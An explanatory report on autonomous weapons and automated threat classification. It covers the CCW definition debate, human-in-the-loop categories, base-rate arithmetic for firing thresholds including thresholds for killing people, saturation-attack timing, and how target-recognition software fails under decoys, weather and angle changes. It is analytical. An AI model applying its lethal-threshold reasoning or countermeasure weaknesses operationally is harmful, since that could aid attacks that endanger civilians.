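# Autonomous Weapons and Automated Threat Classification: The Debate over Targeting Decisions Made by Machines

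## What counts as a targeting decision made by a machine

An autonomous weapon system identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Navies have had weapons like this for more than forty years. The best-known is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots at missiles as they close in on a ship. It entered service with the US Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it, according to legal scholar Aurel Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). So far such weapons have mostly fired at missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. Better sensors and machine learning are now widening the range of targets and places.

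Armed forces also use a large and growing number of decision-support systems, which do not fire weapons. They find, rank or recommend targets for a person, who decides whether to attack. Both these systems and autonomous weapons depend on threat classification, which assigns a detected object or person to a class such as hostile, friendly, civilian or unknown.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose members meet in Geneva and decide by consensus. Thirteen years of talks have produced no binding rules, according to *Killer Robots and the Failure to Regulate AI Warfare* (Overton, 2026), written for the charity Action on Armed Violence. Part of the difficulty is that the parties use the same words to mean different things. "The machine decided" could describe a program that draws a box around a truck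 on an analyst's screen, or a drone that destroys the truck.

### The steps of an attack

Militaries divide an attack into steps. The names differ between forces, but the steps are roughly detect, track, classify, prioritise, decide, engage and assess. Software can do some of the work at each step.

Detecting means picking an object out of the background, such as a radar echo out of clutter or a vehicle out of a field. Tracking means following that object over time, so that a gun fires at the same object the sensor found. Computers do both routinely. Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme, uses computer vision to detect, track and classify objects in video and satellite images.

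To classify an object, software typically compares the sensor readings with a target profile, the set of readings that a weapon treats as a target, such as a radar signature or a shape. Aircraft and vehicles can also be checked through identification friend or foe, in which they answer a coded radio query to show that they are friendly. The software then assigns the object to a category, but Sari cautions that this settles little. Even if everyone agrees that mobile rocket launchers are military objects, the object in front of the sensor may be a lorry.

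Prioritising means ranking the candidates, and armed forces reportedly use AI tools for this too. Deciding means committing to attack one object and not the others. In a planned operation, many people share that decision over days or weeks. When a target turns up unexpectedly, a small team makes it in one sitting. Sari identifies one part of deciding that is hard to automate, which is judging whether a piece of intelligence is credible. That takes a feel for sources and context that nobody has managed to write down as a procedure. Engagement is the use of force against the selected target. Assessment means determining whether the attack worked and whether to fire again.

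Sari finds no existing system that automates all of target selection. Almost every dispute about "machine decisions" is therefore about which steps people have handed to machines and which they have kept.

### One missile and one building

Suppose a missile is flying at a ship that carries a Phalanx. In automatic mode, the system searches, detects the missile, evaluates whether it is a threat, tracks it, fires, and checks whether it has destroyed it. No operator takes part in this cycle, but engineers wrote the criteria for a threat beforehand, and someone on board switched on the automatic mode.

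In a manual mode, the machine still does the search, evaluation and tracking. The computer passes the target it has classified to the gun, which fires only if a sailor orders it to. The sailor can refuse, but has only seconds to decide, and the main evidence available is a track that the computer has already labelled a threat. This human action is the only difference between the two modes, but it places the same gun in a different political category.

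Critics of autonomous weapons have mostly not objected to these guns. The Dutch peace organisation PAX gave some of the reasons in *Increasing Complexity* (2023). The operator is nearby, can notice when the surroundings change, and can adjust the weapon or shut it down. The target profile is also simple (a projectile in the sky), so the operator has a fair chance of understanding what will trigger the gun. PAX worries more about weapons that move around, recognise more complicated targets or work in swarms.

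Unlike a missile, which is a military objective by nature, a house becomes one only through its use or location, and no camera records that directly. A force that follows NATO's procedures might own a tool like Habsora ("the Gospel"), an Israeli decision-support system that reportedly cross-references telephone, imagery and location data. Software of this sort finds that a suspect's telephone is at a particular address, confirms the match against its other sources, and generates an alert.

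An analyst then reads the alert and proposes the house as a candidate target. Other staff check how accurate and recent the intelligence is. In a validation review, reviewers assess whether the house is a lawful military objective and whether the rules of engagement allow an attack, and they can place it on a no-strike list instead. Staff estimate the harm to civilians, and a commander approves a ranked list of targets. The strike crew must positively identify the building before releasing a weapon. Software may have helped at each of these stages, but it did not apply force at any of them.

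That is many more human decisions than the sailor's one, but counting them can be misleading. Sari notes that automated processes sometimes inform a choice that stays open and sometimes leave the operator only to confirm what the system has proposed. If every reviewer relies on the same telephone record, all half a dozen signatures in the file rest on one piece of evidence. When the target is urgent, a single team handles most of these stages in very little time.

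The formal line between decision-support systems and autonomous weapon systems is nevertheless fairly clear. A decision-support system provides information, and at least one human decision comes between its output and the use of force, while an autonomous weapon system goes on to attack without that step. UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* gives a simple example of decision support, in which computer vision points out notable objects to a human operator but cannot respond to them itself.

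### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe how much control a person has over an engagement. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, the machine proceeds unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop it.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly matches the Pentagon's term "semi-autonomous" to a human in the loop and "operator-supervised autonomous" to a human on the loop. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

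These categories describe how a weapon is used more than what type of weapon it is. A switch moves the Phalanx from one category to another. The Altius drones made by the American company Anduril are also hard to classify. They can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks among themselves, and Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop. Yet its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final call on whether to engage, which is a human in the loop. Just Security concludes that a weapon becomes autonomous partly through the choice to let it act alone.

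Commentary on autonomous weapons can easily overlook the difference between aiming and firing. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) cites the Bullfrog, which the US Marine Corps selected in July 2026, as an example of autonomous weapons already in the field. The Bullfrog detects and tracks drones and automatically aims firearms at them. Under the Pentagon's definition, an autonomous weapon "can select and engage targets" without further intervention by an operator, so whether the Bullfrog qualifies depends on whether it can also fire without that intervention.

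A weapon's hardware still limits which modes its user can choose. A munition with no radio link, for example, cannot have a human on the loop after launch, whatever its owner's policy.

### The 2026 characterisation

On 4 September 2026 the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE) adopted a report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, that characterises these weapons in paragraph 25. A United Nations (2026) transcript shows that the chair was still revising that paragraph the day before, and France reminded delegates that the text was not a treaty.

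Paragraph 25 describes a combination of one or more weapons and technological components "operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with fatal results and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), on the blog EJIL: Talk!, Sari objects to two short phrases. One is "operating together". Earlier drafts used narrower wording, such as "functionally integrated combination" in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). Sari argues that under that wording, a component belonged to the weapon system only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station may send useful data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the station was not part of the system. Under the looser phrase, it may be impossible to say in advance which parts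 make up the weapon, because in a modern network they can change from one attack to the next. One sensor may find a candidate target, an analysis program elsewhere may process the data, and whichever launcher is best placed may fire. The chair told delegates that the new phrase has the same meaning and that they were less likely to interpret it differently, but Sari doubts that the meaning is the same.

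The other phrase, "capable of", could be read literally to cover a sensor or an analysis program merely because it could contribute to an autonomous attack, even if it never has. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires states to review new weapons for legality, so equipment that no one thinks of as a weapon might then need such a review. Sari does not call the breadth a mistake, and it has an advantage, since a narrow wording would invite states to divide the same functions among separate devices and declare that none of them is a weapon. But it is unclear whether the delegations intended the wording to reach this far.

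Anduril's Lattice software illustrates the worry. It fuses data from many sensors to detect, track and classify objects, and Sari lists it among decision-support systems because it produces no physical effect. Altius drones coordinate through the same platform. The same code could advise an officer who reads the display and thinks it over, or supply output that drones act on with no one in between. In the second case, Lattice looks very much like a component "operating together" with a weapon.

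A test of capability is also hard to reconcile with the idea that autonomy is a mode of use. A close-in gun in manual mode is still capable of firing by itself, so on a literal reading it would keep the label even while a sailor approves every shot. The condition about loss of life further complicates the gun's classification, since a gun that destroys an incoming missile normally kills nobody, though it could also hit a crewed aircraft. Under the December 2025 draft, a system did not fall outside the characterisation just because it could also be used in ways that kill no one.

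### Three hard cases

If a person approves each attack but has only seconds to do it, there is formally a human in the loop and the system is not classed as autonomous. Some delegations in the GGE anticipated this problem. If a system counts as autonomous only when it identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention, a person who rubber-stamps its proposals is enough to exempt it. Sari accepts this concern. The phrase "without intervention" sets no minimum of time or knowledge, so a quick tap on a screen seems to count as intervention. How much that tap matters depends on whether the person had any information that the machine had not already filtered, and any real chance to refuse. Sari proposes asking which selection tasks people perform and which they leave to the system, instead of arguing over the words "identify", "select" and "engage". By that measure, a person with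 only seconds to approve an attack does very little of the selection, even though the system still does not count as autonomous.

In another case a person sets only the target profile. The Israeli Harpy has worked this way since the early 1990s. It is a loitering munition, an armed drone that waits over an area and then dives on a target. Before launch, people choose hostile air-defence radars as the target category, load a library of their signatures, and set the search area and how certain a match must be. The Harpy then finds a radar that matches and attacks it, even if nobody knew that particular radar was there. Under the GGE's drafts, a system can still be an autonomous weapon when people set these parameters, although one could argue that people selected the target by choosing its category. The chair's draft of June 2026 added an exception for cases where the people planning or carrying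 out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets".

The word "group" is open to interpretation. Just Security describes a hypothetical swarm of drones that a brigade sends against a particular formation of tanks, seen twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is then unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. If they do, software has to judge which tanks in the area belonged to the original formation, and no person has made that judgement. The attack began as a strike on a chosen group but now works more like the Harpy, though nobody has changed a setting.

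The last case is a drone that finishes an attack after losing its radio link. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could pursue a target that the operator had selected even if the connection dropped. This resembles a homing missile in that a person chose the target and the machine carried out the choice, although the person can no longer call off the attack. Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, is harder to classify. Operators selected the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could also adjust course after losing the signal and could identify and prioritise targets with onboard vision.

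Whether a drone that has lost its link makes a targeting decision depends on what its software may do if the chosen target is not where it should be. A drone that may look for a substitute has been given a selection to make, while one that can only strike the chosen target or give up has not. That permission can be a matter of policy. Rafael, the Israeli maker of the SPICE-250 guided munition, has said that the user's own rules determine whether the weapon may strike something else when it cannot find its assigned target.

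### The legal duties and the two sides

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to all of these systems and places its duties on states and people, not on machines. The principle of distinction allows attackers to target only military objectives, combatants, and civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The principle of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets and to avoid, or at least minimise, harm to civilians.

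Opponents argue that people who use autonomous weapons lose control over force. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* that users will often not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. It wants a two-tier approach that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) states the moral objection in its title and calls for a specific ban on anti-personnel systems. Defenders reply that automated weapons can be more precise and so spare civilians, that armed forces already use homing missiles and similar weapons lawfully, and that the right amount of human judgement depends on the weapon and the setting.

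## What error rates and time limits imply

An automated weapon's precision depends partly on where it is used. Even if a classifier's error rates stay the same, nearly all its alarms can be correct in one setting and most can be false in another. Simple arithmetic can explain this difference and show when a person has time to check. The figures in this section are illustrative unless attributed to a named source.

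### False alarms and misses

A false positive is a harmless object that the software classes as a threat, and a false negative is a threat that it classes as harmless. The false positive rate is the share of all harmless objects that the software classes as threats. Sensitivity is the share of all threats that it correctly identifies.

Classifiers usually give each object a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an object counts as a threat. A lower threshold catches more threats but raises more false alarms. A better radar can improve both rates, while moving the threshold improves one and worsens the other. Crews can make this choice at sea. *Integrated Ship Defense* (Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey, 2001) describes a US Navy system that links a ship's sensors to its missiles, guns and decoys and can fire automatically. Officers could choose a "Normal" or a "Sensitive"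 response. In the "Sensitive" setting, the system fired on weaker evidence, which slightly raised the risk of a false engagement.

Suppose a radar is following 1,000 tracks, of which 5 are hostile, and its classifier has a sensitivity of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%. It will flag about 5 hostile tracks and about 10 of the 995 harmless ones, so only one alarm in three is right. Suppose instead that during a raid, 200 of 250 tracks are hostile. The same classifier will flag, on average, 198 hostile tracks and 0.5 of the 50 harmless ones, so more than 99% of its alarms are right.

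The difference comes from the base rate, the share of all observed objects that are threats. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a flagged object is a threat equal the odds before the alarm, multiplied by the sensitivity and divided by the false positive rate. Here an alarm multiplies the odds by 99, from 1:199 to about 1:2 in the quiet sky and from 4:1 to 396:1 in the raid.

A stricter threshold might lower sensitivity to 90% and the false positive rate to 0.1%:

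| Setting | Threshold | True alarms | False alarms | Missed threats | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet sky (5 hostile of 1,000) | Normal | 4.95 | 9.95 | 0.05 | 33% |
| Quiet sky | Strict | 4.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 82% |
| Raid (200 hostile of 250) | Normal | 198 | 0.5 | 2 | 99.7% |
| Raid | Strict | 180 | 0.05 | 20 | 99.97% |

The strict setting removes nine in ten false alarms when the sky is quiet, but during the raid it lets through 18 more missiles and prevents fewer than 0.5 false alarms on average.

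People often get this wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of a mammogram with 80% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate. If 1% of the women screened have breast cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it, yet even physicians sometimes mistake the sensitivity for this figure. The same problem arises in computer security, where Stefan Axelsson warned in 2000 that intrusion detection software needs a very low false alarm rate. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, finds that the field still lacks a clear idea of how low.

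### When an alarm justifies firing

An alarm that is right one time in three may still be worth acting on. Let p be the probability that the object is a threat, C_f the cost of a wrongful engagement and C_m the cost of a miss. Firing is a mistake only if the object is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_f. Holding fire is a mistake only if the object is a threat, so its expected cost is p × C_m. Firing is cheaper when the first is smaller than the second, which rearranges to:

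p > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

This is closely related to Chow's 1957 rule for rejecting uncertain cases. *Removable Defects* (2026) describes the threshold in that rule as "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant". People have to set the penalties that determine it. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) examines when a robot should act on its own predictions. The best policy was to accept every prediction when the penalty for an error was low, and to defer often when that penalty was twenty times the penalty for deferring.

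For a warship far from any air route, a false alarm would be a stray drone or a radar echo. Firing by mistake wastes an interceptor, while failing to fire at a real threat may lose the ship. If the second error is 100 times as bad, the captain should fire whenever the probability of a real threat is above 1/101, or about 1%. That includes the one-in-three alarm, even though it is probably false.

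If an airliner is in the area, firing by mistake might kill 300 passengers, while failing to fire on a real threat might kill 30 sailors. With those numbers, the threshold becomes 300/330, or 91%, and the one-in-three alarm falls far short. For a captain who valued each sailor ten times as highly as each passenger, the threshold would be 50%. The 99.7% figure for alarms during the raid exceeds both thresholds, but it is an average over all of those alarms, and a track that follows a scheduled air route is much more likely to be an airliner than the average flagged track.

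When the target is a person, the harm from failing to attack a real fighter is often small and hard to estimate. A fighter who escapes today may do no further harm, or soldiers may capture them tomorrow. If letting a fighter go leads on average to a twentieth of a death, and wrongly killing a civilian counts as one, the threshold for firing is about a 95% probability that the target is a fighter. For a gunman about to shoot a soldier, it drops to around 50%.

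Fighters are usually a small share of the population, which raises the proportion of alarms that are false. In a town of 10,000 adults with 100 fighters, the example classifier would flag 99 fighters and 99 civilians. To make 95% of its alarms correct, its false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.05%. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) makes the same point about screening air passengers, where even extremely accurate software produces many false positives. Some people would reject any such weighing of lives. The ICRC objects on moral grounds to machines making these decisions at all, wherever the threshold is set.

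The naval engineers reasoned in much the same way. Prengaman and colleagues held that a false action is less acceptable the more damage it could do, and they list the error rates that the Navy's ship-defence specialists generally accept. The limits are one false alert to operators in 24 hours and one false recommendation to fire in x hours, where x is classified. For automatic action, they are one false firing of the close-in gun in 10x hours and one false missile launch in 100x hours, so the specialists would accept a false recommendation to a person a hundred times as often as a false automatic missile launch.

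### How many seconds there are

Fire and hold are not the only choices. Often the best one is to look again, which costs time.

A ship has little time to respond to a missile that skims the sea, because the curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is close. A radar h metres above the sea has a horizon about 4.1 × √h kilometres away, allowing for the way air normally bends radar waves. The missile's height extends the radar's range by the same formula. A radar at 20 m can therefore see a missile flying at 5 m from about 28 km away (18.4 + 9.2). The missile covers that distance in about 90 seconds at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, or in about 30 seconds at 900 metres per second.

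Prengaman and colleagues assumed a shorter horizon of about 10 nautical miles, which leaves 20 seconds to defend against a supersonic missile. They estimated that a typical manual decision takes 15 seconds and concluded that a person could not be in the loop. The remaining five seconds would have to cover everything else, including the interceptor's flight.

Even when there is time for a person to decide, waiting for the decision can leave the ship with fewer shots at each missile. Prengaman and colleagues' formulas show how much this matters. If each shot has an 80% chance of stopping a missile, two shots have a 96% chance and three have a 99.2% chance. The ship has to stop every missile to escape unhurt. Against eight at once, its chance of doing so is 94% with three shots at each and 72% with two, but 17% if waiting for approval leaves time for only one. The formulas assume that shots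 succeed or fail independently, so they overstate the ship's chances if one trick can fool every interceptor.

An operator also has to judge tracks one at a time. At 15 seconds per track, the operator can judge six slow missiles or two fast ones before the first arrives, whereas a computer can evaluate eight missiles at once.

This is why saturation attacks, which bring more missiles than defenders can handle one by one, are the strongest argument for automatic engagement. Defenders have the least time when the base rate of real threats is highest. The targets have nobody aboard, so many of the possible mistakes would do little harm. A reviewer in the raid example would have to check almost 200 alarms to find, on average, half a false one, while missiles kept coming.

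US policy has an exception for this case. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) normally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. It exempts operator-supervised systems that defend crewed platforms or bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks" from this approval. The exemption covers only systems that target materiel, not people.

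Large numbers alone are a weaker argument against requiring human approval. Moscow said that Ukraine sent 1,336 drones into Russia in one attack in November 2026 (ABC News, *Ukraine fires 1,336 drones into Russia in one of war's largest attacks*, 2026). At 15 seconds per decision, one person could review them all in under six hours, and twelve people could do it in under half an hour. A drone flying at 50 metres per second would take more than nine minutes to cover the 28 km in the ship example. Human approval becomes impractical when many weapons converge on one crew at once, which a large raid may or may not achieve.

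### What a human check adds

In the quiet sky, a person usually has time to review each alarm. The classifier has produced about 5 true alarms and 10 false ones. Suppose the reviewer catches 90% of the false alarms and never rejects a true one. One false alarm survives, and 83% of the alarms that pass review are right. If the reviewer also rejects a tenth of the true alarms, that share falls only to 82%, but the defenders now miss about half a threat on average.

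A reviewer needs information that the classifier did not have, such as a radio call, a flight plan or a second sensor of another type, to catch 90% of the false alarms. A reviewer who sees only the same radar track may catch 30%, because the features that caused the software's error look just as convincing to a person. The reviewer then approves seven false alarms, and only 42% of the approved alarms are right.

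Extra reviewers do not help much if they share the same weakness. Two independent reviewers who each catch 90% of the ten false alarms would let through 0.1 of them on average, and 98% of approved alarms would be correct. But if seven of the ten look hostile to anyone who has only the radar data, six reviewers with only that data would still approve all seven.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which a disease affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. A flag from either one, considered alone, means a 6.5% chance of disease. Flags from both mean an 83.1% chance if their errors are independent. If the AI mostly summarises the X-ray that the doctor has already read, its agreement adds almost no evidence.

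People may still treat such agreement as confirmation, an error Amin and colleagues call correlation neglect. In their model, it can lead a person with a useful AI adviser to make worse decisions than they would alone. In the radar example, a commander who wrongly believed that the reviewer had independent information would put an approved alarm at 83%, when the true figure was 42%. With a firing threshold of 50%, the commander would fire when they should hold. Better software may not fix this, because in the model the overlap between what the AI and the person know stays roughly constant as the AI improves, as long as the AI draws on the same pool of information. A new kind of sensor can change that overlap.

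Evidence from outside the military suggests that people and machines often err on the same cases. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared people's forecasts with those of language models and found that their errors were positively correlated. Prompting the models to focus on factors that others may have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that in breast screening, the lesions that radiologists find hard to diagnose are also hard for AI. A radiologist and a program reading the same scan are in much the same position as an officer and a classifier using the same radar track.

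Human review also adds nothing when the reviewer approves the machine's recommendation without checking it. In 2003 a US Patriot missile battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that its computer had classed as a ballistic missile. The operator had approved the recommendation to fire "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him", according to a Center for Naval Analyses report quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. Reviewers' error rates are not constant either. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed more targets when targets were rare and raised more false alarms when they were common.

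### Assumptions that fail in war

The example assumes that 5 of 1,000 tracks are hostile, but a real crew has to estimate this base rate from intelligence, and its estimate may be badly out of date. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's largely automatic operation in the 2003 Iraq war would have suited heavy missile attacks. But in 30 days the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while friendly aircraft made some 41,000 flights. If the example classifier had assessed each flight once, it would have raised about 410 false alarms and 9 true ones.

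Patriot did far better than that, firing on friendly aircraft in two incidents. Still, two of the eleven targets in the Board's account were friendly. The Board reckoned that some 60 batteries could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft, enough for even a very rare failure to kill someone.

Overconfidence and underconfidence both lead to worse decisions. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) analyzes a similar rule for when software should hand a decision to a person. It proves that an error in the estimated probability shifts the effective threshold and that the expected loss rises with the size of the error. A crew will fire too readily if it overestimates the chance of a raid and hesitate during a real one if it underestimates that chance.

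An enemy may also try to make the error rates worse. Suppose that disguise and decoys cut sensitivity from 99% to 60% and raise the false positive rate from 1% to 5%. The quiet sky would then produce 3 true alarms and about 50 false ones, so fewer than 6% of alarms would be correct. Accuracy measured in a test therefore applies only to opponents who behave like those in the test. The Department of Defense requires testing to give sufficient confidence that weapons will work against "adaptive adversaries", but a test can include only the countermeasures that someone has thought of.

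Finally, the firing rule treats every false alarm as equally harmful. Of the ten in the quiet sky, nine might be birds and one an airliner, and the average harm would be a poor estimate for either. The crew may also die if it wrongly holds fire, whereas wrongly firing may kill other people, so those who choose the threshold have a strong reason to set it low.

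## Tests of how well machines recognise targets

The sensitivity and false positive rate needed for the calculations in the previous section have to come from tests in which software labels images that people have already labelled. Published tests seldom report both numbers. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of work on radar images, lists high detection rates with few false alarms among the requirements for a recognition system, but many tests cover only classification, not detection. In these tests, the software receives a small picture of a vehicle and picks one name from a fixed list, so even a perfect score would not show how often it would mistake a farm shed for a tank.

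### High scores, and comparisons with people

Some of the highest scores come from tests on synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image from echoes collected along a flight path and works at night and through cloud. The standard test for more than 25 years has been MSTAR, a set of US military radar images of ten vehicle types. A network trains on images taken looking down at 17° and must then identify the same vehicles at 15°. Guessing would score 10%. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, reached 99.1% with a modern network, and Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*, reached 98% with a vision-language model, which takes in images and answers in words.

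Tests on thermal images and ordinary photographs have also given good results. *YOLOatr* (2025) reports up to 99.6% accuracy on thermal infrared images at distances of up to 5,000 metres, but does not compare accuracy against the false alarm rate. At TNO, a Dutch research organisation, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues tested models on ordinary photographs of 18 types of military vehicle (*Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, 2025). The best model classified 88.5% of the photographs correctly without any training on that set.

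General-purpose models have done less well with images taken from above. In *FUSAR-KLIP* (2025), GPT-5 scored 67 out of 100 on recognising targets in radar images, Gemini 3 scored 40 and Grok-4 scored 29. In *RRS-10K* (2026), Lai, Qi and colleagues tested 52 models on questions about 10,738 overhead images of military scenes and found "only moderate" performance from models without special training.

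Comparisons with people are rarer, and the best-known one involves the Pentagon's Project Maven. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks about 84% of the time, while Maven's algorithms did so about 60% of the time, and under 30% in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's article, adds that Maven's training data emphasised deserts. The summary does not give the number of images, so the size of the gap between analysts and algorithms is uncertain.

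Earlier accuracy figures for Maven varied widely. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* put accuracy at about 80% a week into Maven's first field trials in 2017. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Katrina Manson's history of the project, reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong in early use in Somalia. These figures may not conflict, because a system can classify most objects correctly and still produce mostly false detections if real targets are rare. Kraus describes how Maven later improved and spread to every US service, but gives no newer accuracy figure to compare with the 60%.

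More recently, *Front-to-Back* (Mots'oehli and Babeli, 2026) compared seven vision-language models with 25 people on pictures of civilian traffic. The task was to match a vehicle seen by a front camera to the same vehicle in a later picture from a rear camera. When the pictures were cropped to the vehicles, people were right 92.2% of the time and the best model 76.6%. People did slightly better when they could see the whole scene (94.0%), but the models generally did worse.

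### Why accuracy falls in new conditions

A network learns whatever separates the classes in its training images, which may not be the target. Shaya tested for this by blanking out the centre of each MSTAR image, which removed the vehicle and left a thin frame of ground. A network trained and tested on these frames still identified the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time, so something about the ground evidently differed between vehicle types. Ramirez and colleagues warn of a similar problem in their own data. Three of their eleven target types came from one military site and eight from another, so a model that recognised the terrain could rule out many wrong answers.

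*ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a harder set, with 40 civilian vehicle types in five kinds of surroundings. When Shaya trained a network on sandstone and bare soil, it scored 96.8% on new images from those scenes but only 22.8% in factory, urban and woodland scenes. Hiding the background raised the second figure to 30.8%, so the unfamiliar surroundings had been misleading the network, but most of the drop remained. This may be partly because buildings and trees also alter the vehicle's own radar image, by shadowing it or adding echoes. A network with prior training on about 180,000 radar images still scored only 16.8% in the new scenes.

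Accuracy also depends on the viewing angle. In another of Shaya's experiments, networks trained at a single angle usually scored above 80% on other images from that angle. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. This may be because shadows and the parts of a vehicle that reflect most strongly change with the angle, but Shaya did not test this.

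Van Woerden and colleagues covered parts of their photographs to imitate bad weather. One model's accuracy fell by about 22 percentage points when vertical bars hid 80% of the picture, and by 60 points when streaks of artificial rain covered the same area. The bars leave large pieces of the vehicle intact, while the streaks break up every part of it.

Extra training of one model's final layer on military vehicles raised its accuracy on clear images from 55.6% to 88.0%, but nearly all of the gain disappeared when accuracy was averaged over every amount of artificial snow, from none to total cover. The published figures work out at about 32% with the training and 30% without it. Snow can also impair detection in infrared images. In *WiSE-OD* (2025), one detector's score fell from 77.6 to 7.9 under simulated snow.

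Simulated weather is only a rough guide to real weather, and *ATRNet-STAR* notes that real obstructions look different from the blank patches researchers usually add. For *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, also at TNO, tested a model on real footage from the war in Ukraine. The model had to sort vehicles into broad types, such as trucks and self-propelled artillery, and was right 81% of the time on one video, 88% on another and 45% on a third. The researchers attribute the differences to video quality.

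All of these are changes in the input, which engineers call covariate shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. The set of classes can also change, as when an enemy fields a vehicle that did not exist when the engineers collected their data. Damage causes both kinds of problem. A tank that has lost its turret may no longer match the training images, while a burnt-out tank may still match them well even though it is no longer a threat.

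An enemy can also cause such errors on purpose, with decoys and disguise. Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, argues that computer vision is mature and that the main obstacles to using it are institutional. But Pierson (2026) concedes in *Sensing the Threat* that models risk "rapid obsolescence" if their training data stay the same while adversaries modify equipment and use deception.

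### Confident mistakes

Many classifiers attach a confidence score to each label. The scores are well calibrated if they match how often the labels are correct, so that about 90% of the labels given with 90% confidence are right. Good calibration would make a weak classifier much safer, because its operators would know when to doubt it.

In a 2021 US Air Force trial, experimental targeting software was right perhaps 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The software had learned from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. It then received data from another sensor that looked almost straight down at several missiles. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the trial, blamed the training data and thought the overconfidence more worrying than the low accuracy.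 Under the firing rule in the previous section, a crew with a 50% threshold would fire on a score of 90%, but would hold fire if it knew the true figure.

Part of the explanation is that a typical classifier divides 100% among the classes it was trained on. It does this even when an object belongs to none of those classes or looks nothing like the training images, and it may give one class nearly the whole 100%. Engineers can correct the scores by checking them against fresh examples, but the correction is reliable only if new images resemble those examples.

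Shaya found that gaps in the training data can do the most harm when they affect only some vehicle types. Thirty of the 40 types had training images at the test angle, and the other ten had images only from an angle 45° away. The network named those ten correctly 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when none of the 40 had images at the test angle. It mislabelled about 90% of their images as one of the other thirty types. It scored 69% on those thirty, so someone who checked only them would have thought it fairly competent. Shaya counted labels rather than confidence scores, but the network could not answer "unknown".

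Shaya suggests a remedy that does not require a better network. Because the angle of view is normally known, software could refer an image to an analyst whenever the nearest training image is from a very different angle. It is less settled how the analyst should then use a confidence score. Pierson writes that there is little doctrine for handling such scores and uncertainty in operations.

### Why some classes are harder than others

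A missile in flight is relatively easy to recognise because few harmless objects share its speed, path and radar echo. Tanks are harder to classify because the useful categories are finer. Pierson points out that an intelligence analyst may need to know only that an object is a tank, whereas someone choosing targets may need to tell a T-72 from a T-90. Sites are even harder to classify. Lai and colleagues found that models often confused airports, training grounds and launch sites, which can look alike from above but serve different purposes.

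Whether someone is a "combatant" or "surrendering" depends on what they do and on the circumstances. A man with a rifle may be a soldier, a policeman or a farmer guarding livestock. A soldier lying still may be taking aim or too badly wounded to fight. The correct label for the same image can also change, which engineers call concept shift. For example, a van that carried ammunition yesterday may be carrying a family today.

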